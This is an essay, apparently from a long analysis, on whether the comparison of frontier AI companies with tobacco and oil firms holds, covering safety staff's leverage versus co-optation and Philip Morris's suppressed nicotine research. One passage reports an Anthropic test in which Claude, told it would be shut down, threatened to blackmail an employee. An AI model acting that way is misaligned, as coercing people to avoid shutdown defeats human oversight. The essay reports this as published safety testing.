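# Where the comparison of AI companies with tobacco and oil firms breaks down: safety missions, uncertain harms and the influence of insiders

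## The comparison with tobacco and oil, and where it may fail

A few companies, known as frontier AI companies, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Critics often compare them with cigarette makers and oil companies, whose own scientists understood the dangers of their products long before the firms publicly admitted them.

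The comparison matters to people deciding where to work. The AI companies employ safety staff to reduce the harm their AI may do, through research, policy, testing or security. If an AI company resembles a cigarette maker of the 1950s, a safety researcher who joins it is mostly helping a harmful business look responsible. If it differs in the right ways, the same researcher may hold one of the few jobs from which anyone can change what the company builds. People who take the hopeful view usually point out that some AI companies have safety missions, that most of the feared harm lies in the future, and that few rules exist so far. Those differences might give staff real influence, or they might just make it harder to notice when staff have none.

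"AI is like tobacco" can mean at least three things, though, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

### Hiding what they know

The most familiar charge is concealment. Olivia Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, wrote that companies have lied many times to sell products, and that there is much to suggest AI companies are "knowingly" misleading the public now. Guest points readers to a European Environment Agency collection of case studies about industries and governments that ignored early warnings. This history provides a rough base rate and a fair reason for suspicion, but it is much weaker evidence of concealment than an internal company memo would be.

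Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the same comparison in a November 2025 interview with Anderson Cooper for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. He said that if AI companies do not talk openly about what could go wrong, they could end up like the cigarette or opioid makers, who knew of dangers and kept quiet about them.

Anthropic does publish unflattering results of a kind that a cigarette company of the 1950s would probably not have volunteered. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, the company's researchers describe a test in which they gave their model, Claude, control of an email account at an invented firm. When the emails showed that the firm was about to shut Claude down, and that the one employee who could prevent it was having an affair, Claude produced a blackmail threat.

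Still, a company can be candid about one danger and silent about another. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft search assistant that sometimes threatened its users in early 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never publicly explained its cause. The paper adds that written warnings from engineers can lose any company a lawsuit, so standard legal advice is to be careful about writing them down. On this account, the worst-behaved company might have very little to hide, because its staff never recorded their concerns.

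Other critics make nearly the opposite complaint, that AI companies talk about danger too much. When Anthropic announced that it had stopped a large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of frightening legislators into banning open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. He called this "regulatory capture", according to Rogelberg's *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (2026). In August 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen instead attacked the industry for warning of AI-driven cyberattacks after blocking regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026).

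LeCun and Public Citizen disagree about nearly everything, but they agree that AI companies talk publicly and often about risk. The charge of concealment therefore needs some changes before it fits these companies. Tobacco firms denied the danger while fighting the rules, but an AI company could fight the rules while openly warning of the danger. An outsider who watched only for denial would miss that opposition.

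### Buying influence over research

If a company can shape what independent scientists study, it doesn't have to lie. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares the tobacco industry's funding of universities with that of large technology companies, among which it counts Google, Facebook and OpenAI. It lists four purposes of such funding, drawn from the tobacco literature: to look socially responsible, to sway universities' decisions, to steer the questions individual scientists ask, and to find sympathetic academics who can speak for the industry.

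*The Grey Hoodie Project* examined computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and could establish the funding of 149 of them. Of these, 77 (52%) had received money directly from a large technology company. Of 33 professors who had published at least one paper on the ethics of AI, 19 (58%) had received such money. Including past jobs, internships and graduate funding raised that number to 32.

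That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it counts ties as weak as an internship years ago. The paper's own tables also show that 48 of 83 professors working on AI of any kind had direct funding, which is also 58%. The companies funded AI researchers in general at the same rate as those who wrote about ethics, so the numbers give no sign that they singled out potential critics. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that they did. They argue that money biases research whether or not anyone intends it to, and they note that the tobacco industry's intentions became visible only because lawsuits forced it to release its documents. No comparable archive existed for technology companies.

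They are also frank about why they chose tobacco. Colleagues who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway them, and mentioning cigarettes produced a gut reaction that made them think again. That is a reason to treat the analogy with some care. They themselves call it "polarizing and imperfect", because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and because it is much easier to point to a smoker's death than to show that an algorithm has damaged a democracy.

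Casper and colleagues extend the argument from universities to legislation. They describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies paid to create doubt and then cited that doubt as a reason to wait. They print three unlabelled quotations and ask the reader to guess the subject of each. The quotations come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about smoking, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter about AI by members of Congress. They do sound alike, but that doesn't show who is right, because a paid sceptic and an honest person with thin evidence would both write "We need more evidence". Casper and colleagues make a stronger point when they report that five of the seventeen academics who signed a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had ties to for-profit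 AI companies that the article did not disclose.

### Making a harmful business respectable

The remaining version of the comparison does not depend on lying or bribery. People in the AI safety movement joke that their situation is as if oil drillers and environmental campaigners belonged to a single fossil fuel community, where they socialized together and moved between the two jobs without anybody minding. Climate campaigners would find this absurd, but it is close to normal in AI. Some of the most prominent safety teams work inside the companies that are pushing hardest to make AI more capable, and people worried about AI helped to found and finance several of those companies.

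The defence is serious. The companies pay their safety teams well and give them early access to new models, and the teams do good research. A campaign to shame AI companies would also do the most damage to those that respond to public pressure, and give the lead to rivals that care less. But even if everyone involved is sincere and competent, a company can gain more from having a safety team than the public does, because it employs its own critics and can point to them whenever someone proposes a law.

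There is some evidence that outside partners lend AI companies respectability. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others set up the Partnership on AI in 2016 to work out good practice, and invited universities and civil liberties groups to join. Abdalla and Abdalla quote one assessment that the presence of these groups ended up "serving a legitimating function". The human rights organisation Access Now left, saying it had not found that the partnership changed how member companies behaved. Employees, unlike outside partners, work on the product itself. This makes the respectability charge hardest to judge in their case, and it is why the supposed differences from tobacco and oil matter so much to that charge.

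### The three claimed differences

**Founding mission and recruitment.** The founders of some AI companies gave safety or public benefit as a reason for creating them, and these companies recruit people partly for their commitment to safety. Such a company can be called a mission-founded lab. By contrast, a chemist who joined a cigarette company in 1955 entered a business that already depended on a harmful product, which had been on sale long before anyone recognised the harm.

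OpenAI and Anthropic fit the description. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose founders warned that human-level AI could do immense damage if people built or used it badly. Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021, saying that they wanted a different approach to safety. CBS News reported that by late 2025 Anthropic had just over 2,000 employees and about 60 research teams working on threats, safeguards and economic effects. Both companies are now public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The directors have a great deal of discretion over how to balance the two.

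Google DeepMind began with a safety motive, but its staff now answer to a search and advertising business. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and Hassabis has said that it might be best to pause and study such systems as they come close. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with its own AI group, Google Brain, in 2023.

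Meta had no founding safety mission. Mark Zuckerberg started Facebook as a social network, took up AI later, and has called warnings of human extinction from AI irresponsible. An argument based on founding missions therefore applies to only some frontier AI companies.

Most of the harm people fear from AI has not happened yet, or has happened only on a small scale. Rogelberg reports that Amodei has described the risks in stages, with bias and misinformation now, then the misuse of dangerous scientific and engineering knowledge, and eventually systems so autonomous that humans lose control of them. By contrast, smoking was already killing people when cigarette companies began to dispute the evidence.

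This difference is weaker than it looks. AI companies already face lawsuits over some harms. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) lists a suit by Florida against OpenAI, a settlement by the chatbot company Character.AI, and rulings that chatbots are not protected by Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the emphasis on the future is part of the problem. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf says that Anthropic has concentrated on possible catastrophes since its first safety policy and neglected harm from the chatbots people use today.

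Prospective harm distinguishes AI fairly well from tobacco but hardly at all from oil, because climate change was also once a forecast. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on early research into global warming and the ozone hole, in which scientists predicted the damage before anyone could detect it. An oil company scientist in the late 1970s had roughly the same problem as an AI safety researcher today.

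Uncertainty about harm could strengthen or weaken employees' influence. The people best placed to forecast the harm often work inside the company, and managers may have to listen to them. But a harm that is only predicted has no victims who can sue, and each release that goes well makes worried employees seem a little less credible. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose earlier successful launches helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the launch that killed its crew.

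Governments have only begun to write rules for AI. Casper and colleagues listed fifteen measures that would make developers produce evidence about risk, such as registering their models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By February 2025 the European Union had adopted nine of them in full and five in part. The United States had adopted one, a government institute for studying AI. A year later the country still had no federal rules on AI safety, according to Rogelberg, although 38 states had adopted some transparency or safety measures.

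AI regulation is young, but so was tobacco regulation in 1954, when cigarettes carried no health warning in the United States. Congress did not require one until 1965. Some AI companies ask to be regulated, which may be new. Amodei publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that favours AI safety rules. That group opposes others backed by OpenAI's investors, so even the labs founded with a mission are not united on regulation.

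Weak law also makes each company's safety framework more important. The framework is a published set of rules on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Safety staff help write these rules, so company employees have a role that an independent government inspector might have in an older industry.

### Telling influence from cover

The argument so far depends on whether safety staff have leverage, meaning the ability to make a company give up something it values when it otherwise would not have. A company that lets its safety researchers publish papers, or doubles the size of their team, does not necessarily show that they have leverage, because it may have been glad to do so.

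The opposite of leverage is co-optation, a term the American sociologist Philip Selznick established in the study of organisations. His 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority examined a federal agency that built dams and supplied electricity in a poor region of the American South. The agency needed local support, and got it partly by giving the region's established farming interests a say in its agricultural programme. From this case, Selznick defined co-optation as absorbing "new elements" into an organisation's leadership or policy-making structure as a means of "averting threats to its stability or existence" (quoted in Betz, 1964, *Philip Selznick*).

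Selznick's definition of co-optation leaves open what the newcomers get in return. The farming interests got quite a lot, and shifted the agency's programme in their favour. On Betz's reading, Selznick also thought that leaders can never run an organisation by formal command alone. They have to win consent, and informal groups inside can bend official policy. His book, *TVA and the Grass Roots*, led later scholars to study organisations as places of political struggle between interest groups, according to *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021). In arguments about AI companies, co-optation has come to mean, more narrowly, absorbing critics into an organisation so that they lend it legitimacy without changing its main decisions. This narrower sense is more useful for judging safety staff, because critics who do change the main decisions have leverage, whatever else the company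 gains from having them.

From the outside the two can look identical, with the same job titles, the same published research and the same sincere people. Three questions help to separate them, in a cigarette company as much as in an AI lab:

1. What did staff change that cost the company something?
2. Who could reverse it?
3. Could an outsider have told influence from cover at the time?

It is hard to establish how much an AI company sacrifices for safety. Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and made things harder for itself with its safety work. The month before, he had told *Fortune* that "businesses value trust and reliability". Both remarks can be true, but if safety attracts customers, some of what looks like sacrifice is marketing. Observers can distinguish the two only by examining particular decisions, such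 as a delayed release or a refused contract.

The question about reversal is there because a concession can be real and still not last. A concession that staff win is more durable if undoing it would take a vote of the board, a court or a legislature than if the chief executive can withdraw it at will.

The tobacco industry is easier to judge now that anyone can read its files, but an employee, a journalist or a legislator has to judge a company while its files are still closed. Amodei answered the accusation of "safety theater" by saying that people can verify some of Anthropic's claims today, while others "will depend on the future". That is reasonable, but outsiders still have to wait to check those other claims. Casper and colleagues would shorten the wait by requiring companies to document their risks and show the records to regulators. Without such records, much of the evidence comes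 from people who leave. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, wrote of having seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Readers learn from this that there was pressure, but not which decisions it changed.

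## How a safety mission could strengthen or weaken staff

A company that advertises a safety mission attracts people who worry about AI. Those people may be unusually willing to fight their managers over a dangerous release, but also unusually reluctant to quit, because they think the work matters too much to hand to somebody who cares less.

### Why managers might have to listen

Few people both understand the newest AI models well enough to test them and care a great deal about what the tests find. A lab founded on a safety mission has sought out these people. It would struggle to replace a group that quit, particularly once potential recruits heard why.

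Their objections would also carry weight in public. An employee who calls a model dangerous risks a salary, friendships and usually shares, while a competitor who does so obviously stands to gain. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could end humanity. He left two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

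Staff can also appeal to the company's mission when they object to its decisions. A chemist who wanted a cigarette company to withdraw a brand had little to appeal to except conscience, but a researcher at an AI lab founded on a mission can ask how a release fits the founders' stated reasons for starting the lab. This works best when staff can hold managers to a specific pledge, such as delaying a model until it passes certain tests. A pledge to help the world through the arrival of advanced AI is much less useful, because managers can use it to justify speeding up as easily as slowing down.

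### Why staff might never use that power

The most common reason for staying is the replacement argument. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt (2024) urged people not to take safety jobs at the leading labs. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk where Remmelt had also posted the piece, gave the standard answer: "If you don't take that job, someone less qualified will." By this argument, the replacement would probably also care less about safety, and the company would get its good publicity anyway.

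This is in tension with the claim that such people are hard to replace. The worse someone's replacement would be, the more they achieve by staying, but the more the company would lose if they left, so their threat to leave should also be more powerful. Someone hard to replace who concludes that they must therefore never leave has given up that threat in advance.

A safety-minded employee's leverage also depends on what their replacement would be worse at. Managers might be satisfied with a new hire who writes equally good code and worries less about catastrophe. The employee would then have a good reason to stay but little power to bargain by threatening to quit, because the public would bear most of the loss.

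The companies rely on a version of the same argument, that someone will build powerful AI, so it had better be them. Most people who join a mission-founded lab have already accepted some of this. If a researcher asks for a three-month delay and her manager replies that a less careful rival will use those months to get ahead, she can't easily dismiss the reply, because it is close to her own reason for taking the job. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio does dismiss it. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) writes that each American company claims that only it would deploy the technology morally, and he rejects the claim from all of them.

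Employees who own shares lose money whenever safety measures reduce the company's sales. Few would knowingly approve a dangerous model to protect their shares, but they might examine the case for a delay more sceptically than the case against one. Working beside colleagues who all believe in the company probably has a similar effect, which would remain even if they gave up their shares.

All of this can happen even if everyone is sincere. Sincere staff are better cover, because a journalist who interviewed a cynical safety team would soon notice the cynicism. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese blog post, summarises *New York* magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They knew about the risks when they joined, but later lost trust in their leaders, who listened carefully and promised changes without making them. The post also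 reports that Anthropic consulted religious thinkers about the morality of its models but would not explain how their advice affected decisions. One of the thinkers wondered whether the company mainly wanted the religious credibility. The post is a second-hand account of people who chose to leave, so it probably makes the companies look worse than a survey of all their staff would.

### A worked example of leverage

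Some invented numbers show how these effects combine. Staff might threaten to resign together or to object in public. Their leverage is roughly the chance that they carry out the threat, multiplied by the damage that would do to the company.

| Company | Chance that staff act | Cost to the company | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firm | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
| Mission-founded lab, willing staff | 0.2 | 40 | 8 |
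| Mission-founded lab, reluctant staff | 0.05 | 40 | 2 |

Losing staff does four times as much harm to the mission-founded lab as to the ordinary firm, because they are harder to replace and their departure does more damage to its reputation. The lab's staff therefore have far more leverage than ordinary employees if they are only somewhat less willing to act, but less if they almost never act. The two groups have equal leverage when the chance that the lab's staff act is 0.075, since 0.075 × 40 = 3, the same as at the ordinary firm. On these numbers, a mission strengthens staff if it leaves them more than a quarter as willing to act as ordinary employees.

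Now suppose that the staff want a delay that would cost the company 5. Managers who cared only about cost would grant it in the second row of the table and refuse it in the other two. But their decision would depend on their own estimate of the chance that staff will leave. If a team has called five releases reckless and stayed through all of them, its managers have learned to estimate that chance as low.

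The example treats willingness and cost as separate, but they are probably correlated. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) suggests why. It studies organisations such as public agencies and non-profits, which often employ people who believe in the mission, and argues that matching workers with a mission they share makes the organisation more efficient and reduces its need for strong financial incentives.

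In a simple version of their model, a project is worth π to the employer if it succeeds. The worker chooses an effort e, which is also the probability of success, at a personal cost of e²/2. If the project succeeds, the worker gets a bonus b and a private satisfaction θ from advancing the mission. The worker does best by choosing e = b + θ. The employer keeps π − b after a success and does best by setting the bonus at (π − θ)/2, which makes effort (π + θ)/2.

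If π = 0.8, a worker who is indifferent to the mission (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.4 and makes an effort of 0.4, so the employer's expected gain is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A believer with θ = 0.4 gets a bonus of only 0.2 but makes an effort of 0.6, which raises the expected gain to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Replacing the believer with an indifferent worker would therefore reduce the employer's expected gain by more than half, which supports the hopeful view.

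But the believer is better off too. Net of the cost of effort, the worker gains e²/2, which is 0.18 for the believer and 0.08 for the indifferent worker. An indifferent worker can move to a similar firm and lose nothing, while a believer who moves to a firm with no mission loses 0.10. So the satisfaction that makes believers more valuable to the firm also gives them a reason to stay, even before counting shares or the replacement argument.

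Besley and Ghatak also warn that matching can "entrench bureaucratic conservatism and resistance to innovations". This resistance could be welcome at an AI lab if staff who joined for safety oppose a shift towards commercial goals. But people who joined to build powerful AI safely might also resist a decision to stop building it. Managers who want a different mission can hire people who prefer it and wait for the others to leave.

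The model is limited as evidence about frontier AI companies. It does not include resignation threats or public campaigns, and most of the organisations it describes have no shareholders. Frontier AI companies offer both a mission and large financial rewards, and the model gives no reason to think that the mission would outweigh the rewards when the two conflict.

### What an outsider can infer

Outsiders can't observe any of the numbers in the table, so they have to infer them from what a company does in public. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far each kind of evidence should change their estimates. The numbers in this calculation are invented too.

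Imagine an outsider who thinks it equally likely that a company yields to its safety staff and that it doesn't. She then learns that the company hires sincere people for these jobs. A company that yields to its staff would very probably do this, say with a chance of 0.9. But so would a company that only wants to look safe, because sincere people look better, so give that a chance of 0.8. The probability that the company yields becomes

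(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53.

She has learned almost nothing. Suppose she learns instead that the company gave up a planned release because its safety staff objected. Even a company that yields wouldn't do this often, so say 0.3, but a company that ignores its staff would hardly ever do it, so say 0.05. Now the probability is

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.86.

The strength of evidence depends on how much more likely it is from one company than from the other. The abandoned release is six times as likely from a company that yields, while sincere hiring is only 1.125 times as likely. It would take about fifteen independent facts as weak as sincere hiring to equal one abandoned release, and fifteen thoughtful blog posts from the same team are far from independent.

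An outsider learns little from never hearing of an abandoned release. The probability that the company yields to its staff falls only to 42%, because most companies that do yield would have no abandoned release to show.

She also has to know why the release was abandoned. Companies drop products that are late or disappointing, and a company could make itself look very responsible by crediting its safety team each time. If a company that ignores its staff had a 0.2 chance of making such an announcement, instead of 0.05, the 86% would fall to 60%.

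### Whether talk of catastrophe serves the companies

Many critics go further and argue that the companies' warnings are themselves a business strategy. Kayser-Bril (2026) made this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making. Cigarette companies asked for more research, but in his view AI executives draw attention to future catastrophes to make the harms people suffer today look small. He points out that even the nuclear power industry always played down its risks.

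Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing. An American government document from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021 discuss the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, some technology executives, including Elon Musk, signed a call for a pause on new language models, but none of them paused. In September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May. In the same speech she praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed, and a few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

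The hypocrisy over the pause is real, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is an obvious alternative explanation for the rest of the timing. It startled many people with no commercial stake in AI, and Bengio says it changed his mind. The final AI Act also put extra duties on the makers of the most capable models because of large-scale risks, which would be a surprising result for a campaign of distraction. Kayser-Bril himself doubts there was any secret meeting, and thinks the executives more likely noticed that the story worked and promoted it.

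Alexander (2026) replied to these accusations in October, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He distinguishes three motives that critics suspect: advertising how powerful the product is, distracting people from present harms, and persuading governments to ban smaller competitors. He argues that all three are "clearly false" because experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried, and because the leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies.

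For expert opinion, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something similarly bad and permanent, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. He also cites Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. LeCun now runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, so a financial stake in AI doesn't reliably lead people to predict disaster.

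The experts are a little less independent than Alexander suggests. He describes Hinton as unaffiliated, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak about the danger. Academics take company money too, as Abdalla and Abdalla found at four universities. Still, research grants seem unlikely to produce a belief that the funder's product might kill everyone.

His evidence about the leaders is better. Dario Amodei took part in a long debate about how to prevent an AI catastrophe in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. In a 2017 podcast, as an OpenAI employee, he described a safety team that so far consisted of himself and one colleague, and he feared a race in which companies would neglect safety. The 2013 debate took place about a decade before Claude existed, which suggests that he did not invent these worries to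 sell it.

Alexander has the better argument about motive, at least for Amodei. Kayser-Bril's complaint about effects still holds, because a warning about 2035 can crowd out discussion of deepfakes even if it is sincere. Sincere belief also doesn't show that the people who hold it have any influence.

Alexander's own history of OpenAI illustrates this. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise the company on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed that OpenAI prevent an arms race by forming a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body. He told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. According to Alexander, Amodei led a faction for safety and Brockman one for business, and Brockman usually won. The episode is good evidence that Amodei meant what he said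 and that his sincerity did not get him his way.

The pressure Hedley described also affects companies with sincere leaders. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind is too damaging. Benton includes Anthropic in this, and says its better record on serious incidents is partly luck.

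### The 2024 argument against taking the job

Remmelt's post of February 2024 went further than doubting that safety staff have influence. It claimed that, on average, they do harm. Remmelt published it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, and gave four reasons:

1. Safety researchers can't catch up, because engineers keep making the models larger and connecting them to more things.
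2. Their research helps the business. Techniques for inspecting and controlling a model also make it easier to sell, and a report on a dangerous ability can inspire someone to build it.
3. Competition changes companies, and managers can order staff to do work they never signed up for.
4. A visible safety effort helps a company to recruit idealists, lobby politicians and reassure customers. Remmelt calls this "safety-washing".

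Owen Cotton-Barratt, who gave the most careful answer, thought that weak research and shifting priorities could make these jobs less useful but not harmful. He thought safety-washing could in principle make them harmful, but that this would imply the world would be better off if AI companies spent less on safety. He wanted very robust arguments before accepting such a strange conclusion.

He then summarized Remmelt's view as the claim that safety teams improve a company's perceived safety much more than its actual safety, and Remmelt agreed. The argument depends heavily on the first reason. Remmelt believes that nobody can make general-purpose models safe at anything like their present rate of growth, and if that is true, a safety team can produce little except reassurance. Cotton-Barratt was more hopeful. He doubted that methods for controlling AI would work on arbitrarily powerful systems,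 but thought they might work for long enough to get important safety research out of the AI itself. They disagreed more about whether the technical problem can be solved than about how companies behave.

Cotton-Barratt also doubted that investors and regulators could tell an excellent safety team from a mediocre one. If they can't, a talented researcher who turns down the job does little harm to the company's reputation. This fits the first Bayes calculation, in which sincere hiring hardly changes a careful outsider's opinion. Safety-washing presumably works on careless outsiders, who give a sincere safety team as much weight as an abandoned release.

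Derek Shiller defended even a purely ceremonial job. He argued that someone in it could keep track of what the company is doing, eat lunch with the people building the models, and leave written warnings that might matter later. He added that company politics might change. Remmelt replied that company politics had so far moved in the direction competition pushed it.

A LessWrong commenter went further and recommended jobs that make AI more capable, partly because colleagues can dismiss a safety specialist's worries about safety more easily than an engineer's. The commenter may be right about persuasion, but the recommendation also shows that people can extend the replacement argument far enough to justify doing the dangerous work themselves.

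Much of the dispute concerned 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic on its website. Benjamin Hilton, who worked there, replied that a job at a leading lab, even outside safety, could be the best step for some readers. His colleague Conor Barnes restored some missing links to the organisation's article on the downsides and removed one Anthropic job from the list. Another commenter asked whether these recommendations lend the companies some of 80,000 Hours' good reputation. That would be an indirect form of co-optation, since the adviser never joins the company.

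Remmelt replied that the replacement argument considers only one person at a time. If 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending the labs and explained why, a whole community might begin to resist them. Remmelt would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" take the jobs. In terms of the worked example, people refusing together would raise the cost to the company, but many would have to take part, and Remmelt had no way to make them.

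The two sides came closest on whistleblowing. Shiller had said that employees can expose reckless behaviour and outsiders can't. Remmelt called this "the crux for me", since the jobs might be worth having if some employees really did it. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a later post on the same forum, argues that the claim might grow stronger with time because outsiders will find it harder to know when a danger point has arrived as companies use more unreleased models internally.

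In 2024 a LessWrong commenter explained the lack of whistleblowers by saying that the models were not dangerous yet. Remmelt didn't want to wait until they were, because by then the companies would have too much money and political power to restrain. Remmelt wanted evidence that a court could use, for example about copyrighted training data or the treatment of low-paid workers. Coxon's warning in 2026 required sacrifice and reached an enormous audience, but it was a broad statement about where AI is heading, and he made it as he was leaving.

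## Cigarette company scientists, 1953 to 1998

In mid-December 1953, the heads of America's big cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and, according to PBS's *A Council of War*, the executives feared for the survival of their industry. Every major company attended except Liggett & Myers. Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, had organised the meeting and invited the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton.

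*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that John Hill, the head of Hill & Knowlton, persuaded the executives to fund science rather than shun it, because research could itself be used to sow doubt. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which Hill & Knowlton ran for them, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement" in newspapers across the country. In it they promised to safeguard smokers' health, support disinterested research and tell the public what it found, according to *The Defendants Caused the Charged Mailings and Wire Transmissions*. That document is part of the findings that the American government later asked a court to adopt in a racketeering case against the industry.

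In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that scientists had not reached a consensus on the harms of smoking in the 1950s. They reached one with the Surgeon General's report of 1964. But she also found that the companies recognised the growing evidence internally before then, while denying it in public. A scientist who joined one of them in the 1980s was therefore joining a company that already sold a harmful product and whose lawyers had defended its public position for decades.

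### Nicotine experiments at Philip Morris

Victor DeNoble, a psychologist who had studied alcohol addiction in rats and monkeys, joined Philip Morris in April 1980. The company wanted a chemical similar to nicotine that would have the same rewarding effect on the brain without straining the heart, and it hired him to build a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia, to test candidates. In *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, he recalled thinking that a tobacco company was asking him to "make the product safer".

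DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele first needed to measure how much rats wanted ordinary nicotine. They put a rat with a tube in its vein into a chamber with two levers, one that delivered a dose and one that did nothing. The rats kept pressing for nicotine. DeNoble and Mele then gave some rats a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, and these rats did not press for it. Rats given a different drug, which blocks nicotine only in the rest of the body, kept pressing, which showed that the rats wanted nicotine for its effects on the brain.

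The experiment used 18 rats and, as DeNoble told his managers, did not prove that nicotine is addictive. Rats worked less hard for nicotine than for cocaine. But they don't work very hard for alcohol either, and government scientists used the same procedure to judge whether people were likely to abuse a drug.

When sued, cigarette companies argued that smokers had chosen freely to smoke, so evidence of addiction was a serious problem for their lawyers. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris documents, quotes an internal memo in which the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, called addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have".

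In late 1982 DeNoble presented his work to executives in New York. One of them, Ross Millhiser, asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". The company nevertheless gave DeNoble permission in January 1983 to submit the results to the journal *Psychopharmacology*, which accepted them. In July, two months before publication, his managers told him to withdraw the paper, and in August they promoted him.

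That November the company's president, Shep Pollack, came to watch the rats and asked whether this meant nicotine was addicting. A company lawyer, Fred Newman, told DeNoble not to answer. In January 1984 managers told the laboratory to expand. On 5 April they closed it, ordered DeNoble to kill the animals that day, and said the work conflicted with the industry's position in litigation.

DeNoble had been promoted and an expansion was planned, so he appeared to be doing well until the afternoon he lost his laboratory. Outsiders could not have seen even these signs. Staff brought the rats in at night or very early in the morning, and only managers at director level or above could read his reports.

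The company also found uses for his work that had little to do with safety. When he and Mele found that acetaldehyde, another chemical in smoke, strengthened nicotine's effect on rats, executives discussed using the best ratio of the two in a product for South America. DeNoble did not know whether they ever did. Managers asked him to write critiques of public health reports on addiction as if he were an outside academic who had never seen the company's data. They encouraged him to publish only one study, which found no change in rats' behaviour when they stopped receiving nicotine. In a 1983 memo, his supervisor called that result "most important" for the industry.

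After leaving Philip Morris, DeNoble asked for permission to publish, and the company refused. In 1986 he and Mele sent the lever paper to *Psychopharmacology* anyway, but the company's lawyer threatened action under his lifelong secrecy agreement, and he withdrew it a second time. The journal finally published it in 2006, 23 years after first accepting it. DeNoble testified from memory as a government witness about twenty years after the events, and he could not remember every reason his managers gave him. But the surviving promotion memo and lawyer's letters support important parts of his account.

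### Liggett's XA project

Liggett, which had stayed away from the Plaza Hotel meeting, came closer than Philip Morris to selling a safer cigarette. Its researchers sprayed tobacco with magnesium nitrate and a palladium salt, which lowered certain cancer-causing compounds in the smoke. By 1976, they and an outside firm, Arthur D. Little, had painted tar from these cigarettes onto the skin of mice and found it 78% to 100% less carcinogenic, according to *Written Direct Testimony of Jeffrey E. Harris, M.D., Ph.D*. The researchers worried that the added nitrate might create other carcinogens, and planned to trap those with a carbon filter.

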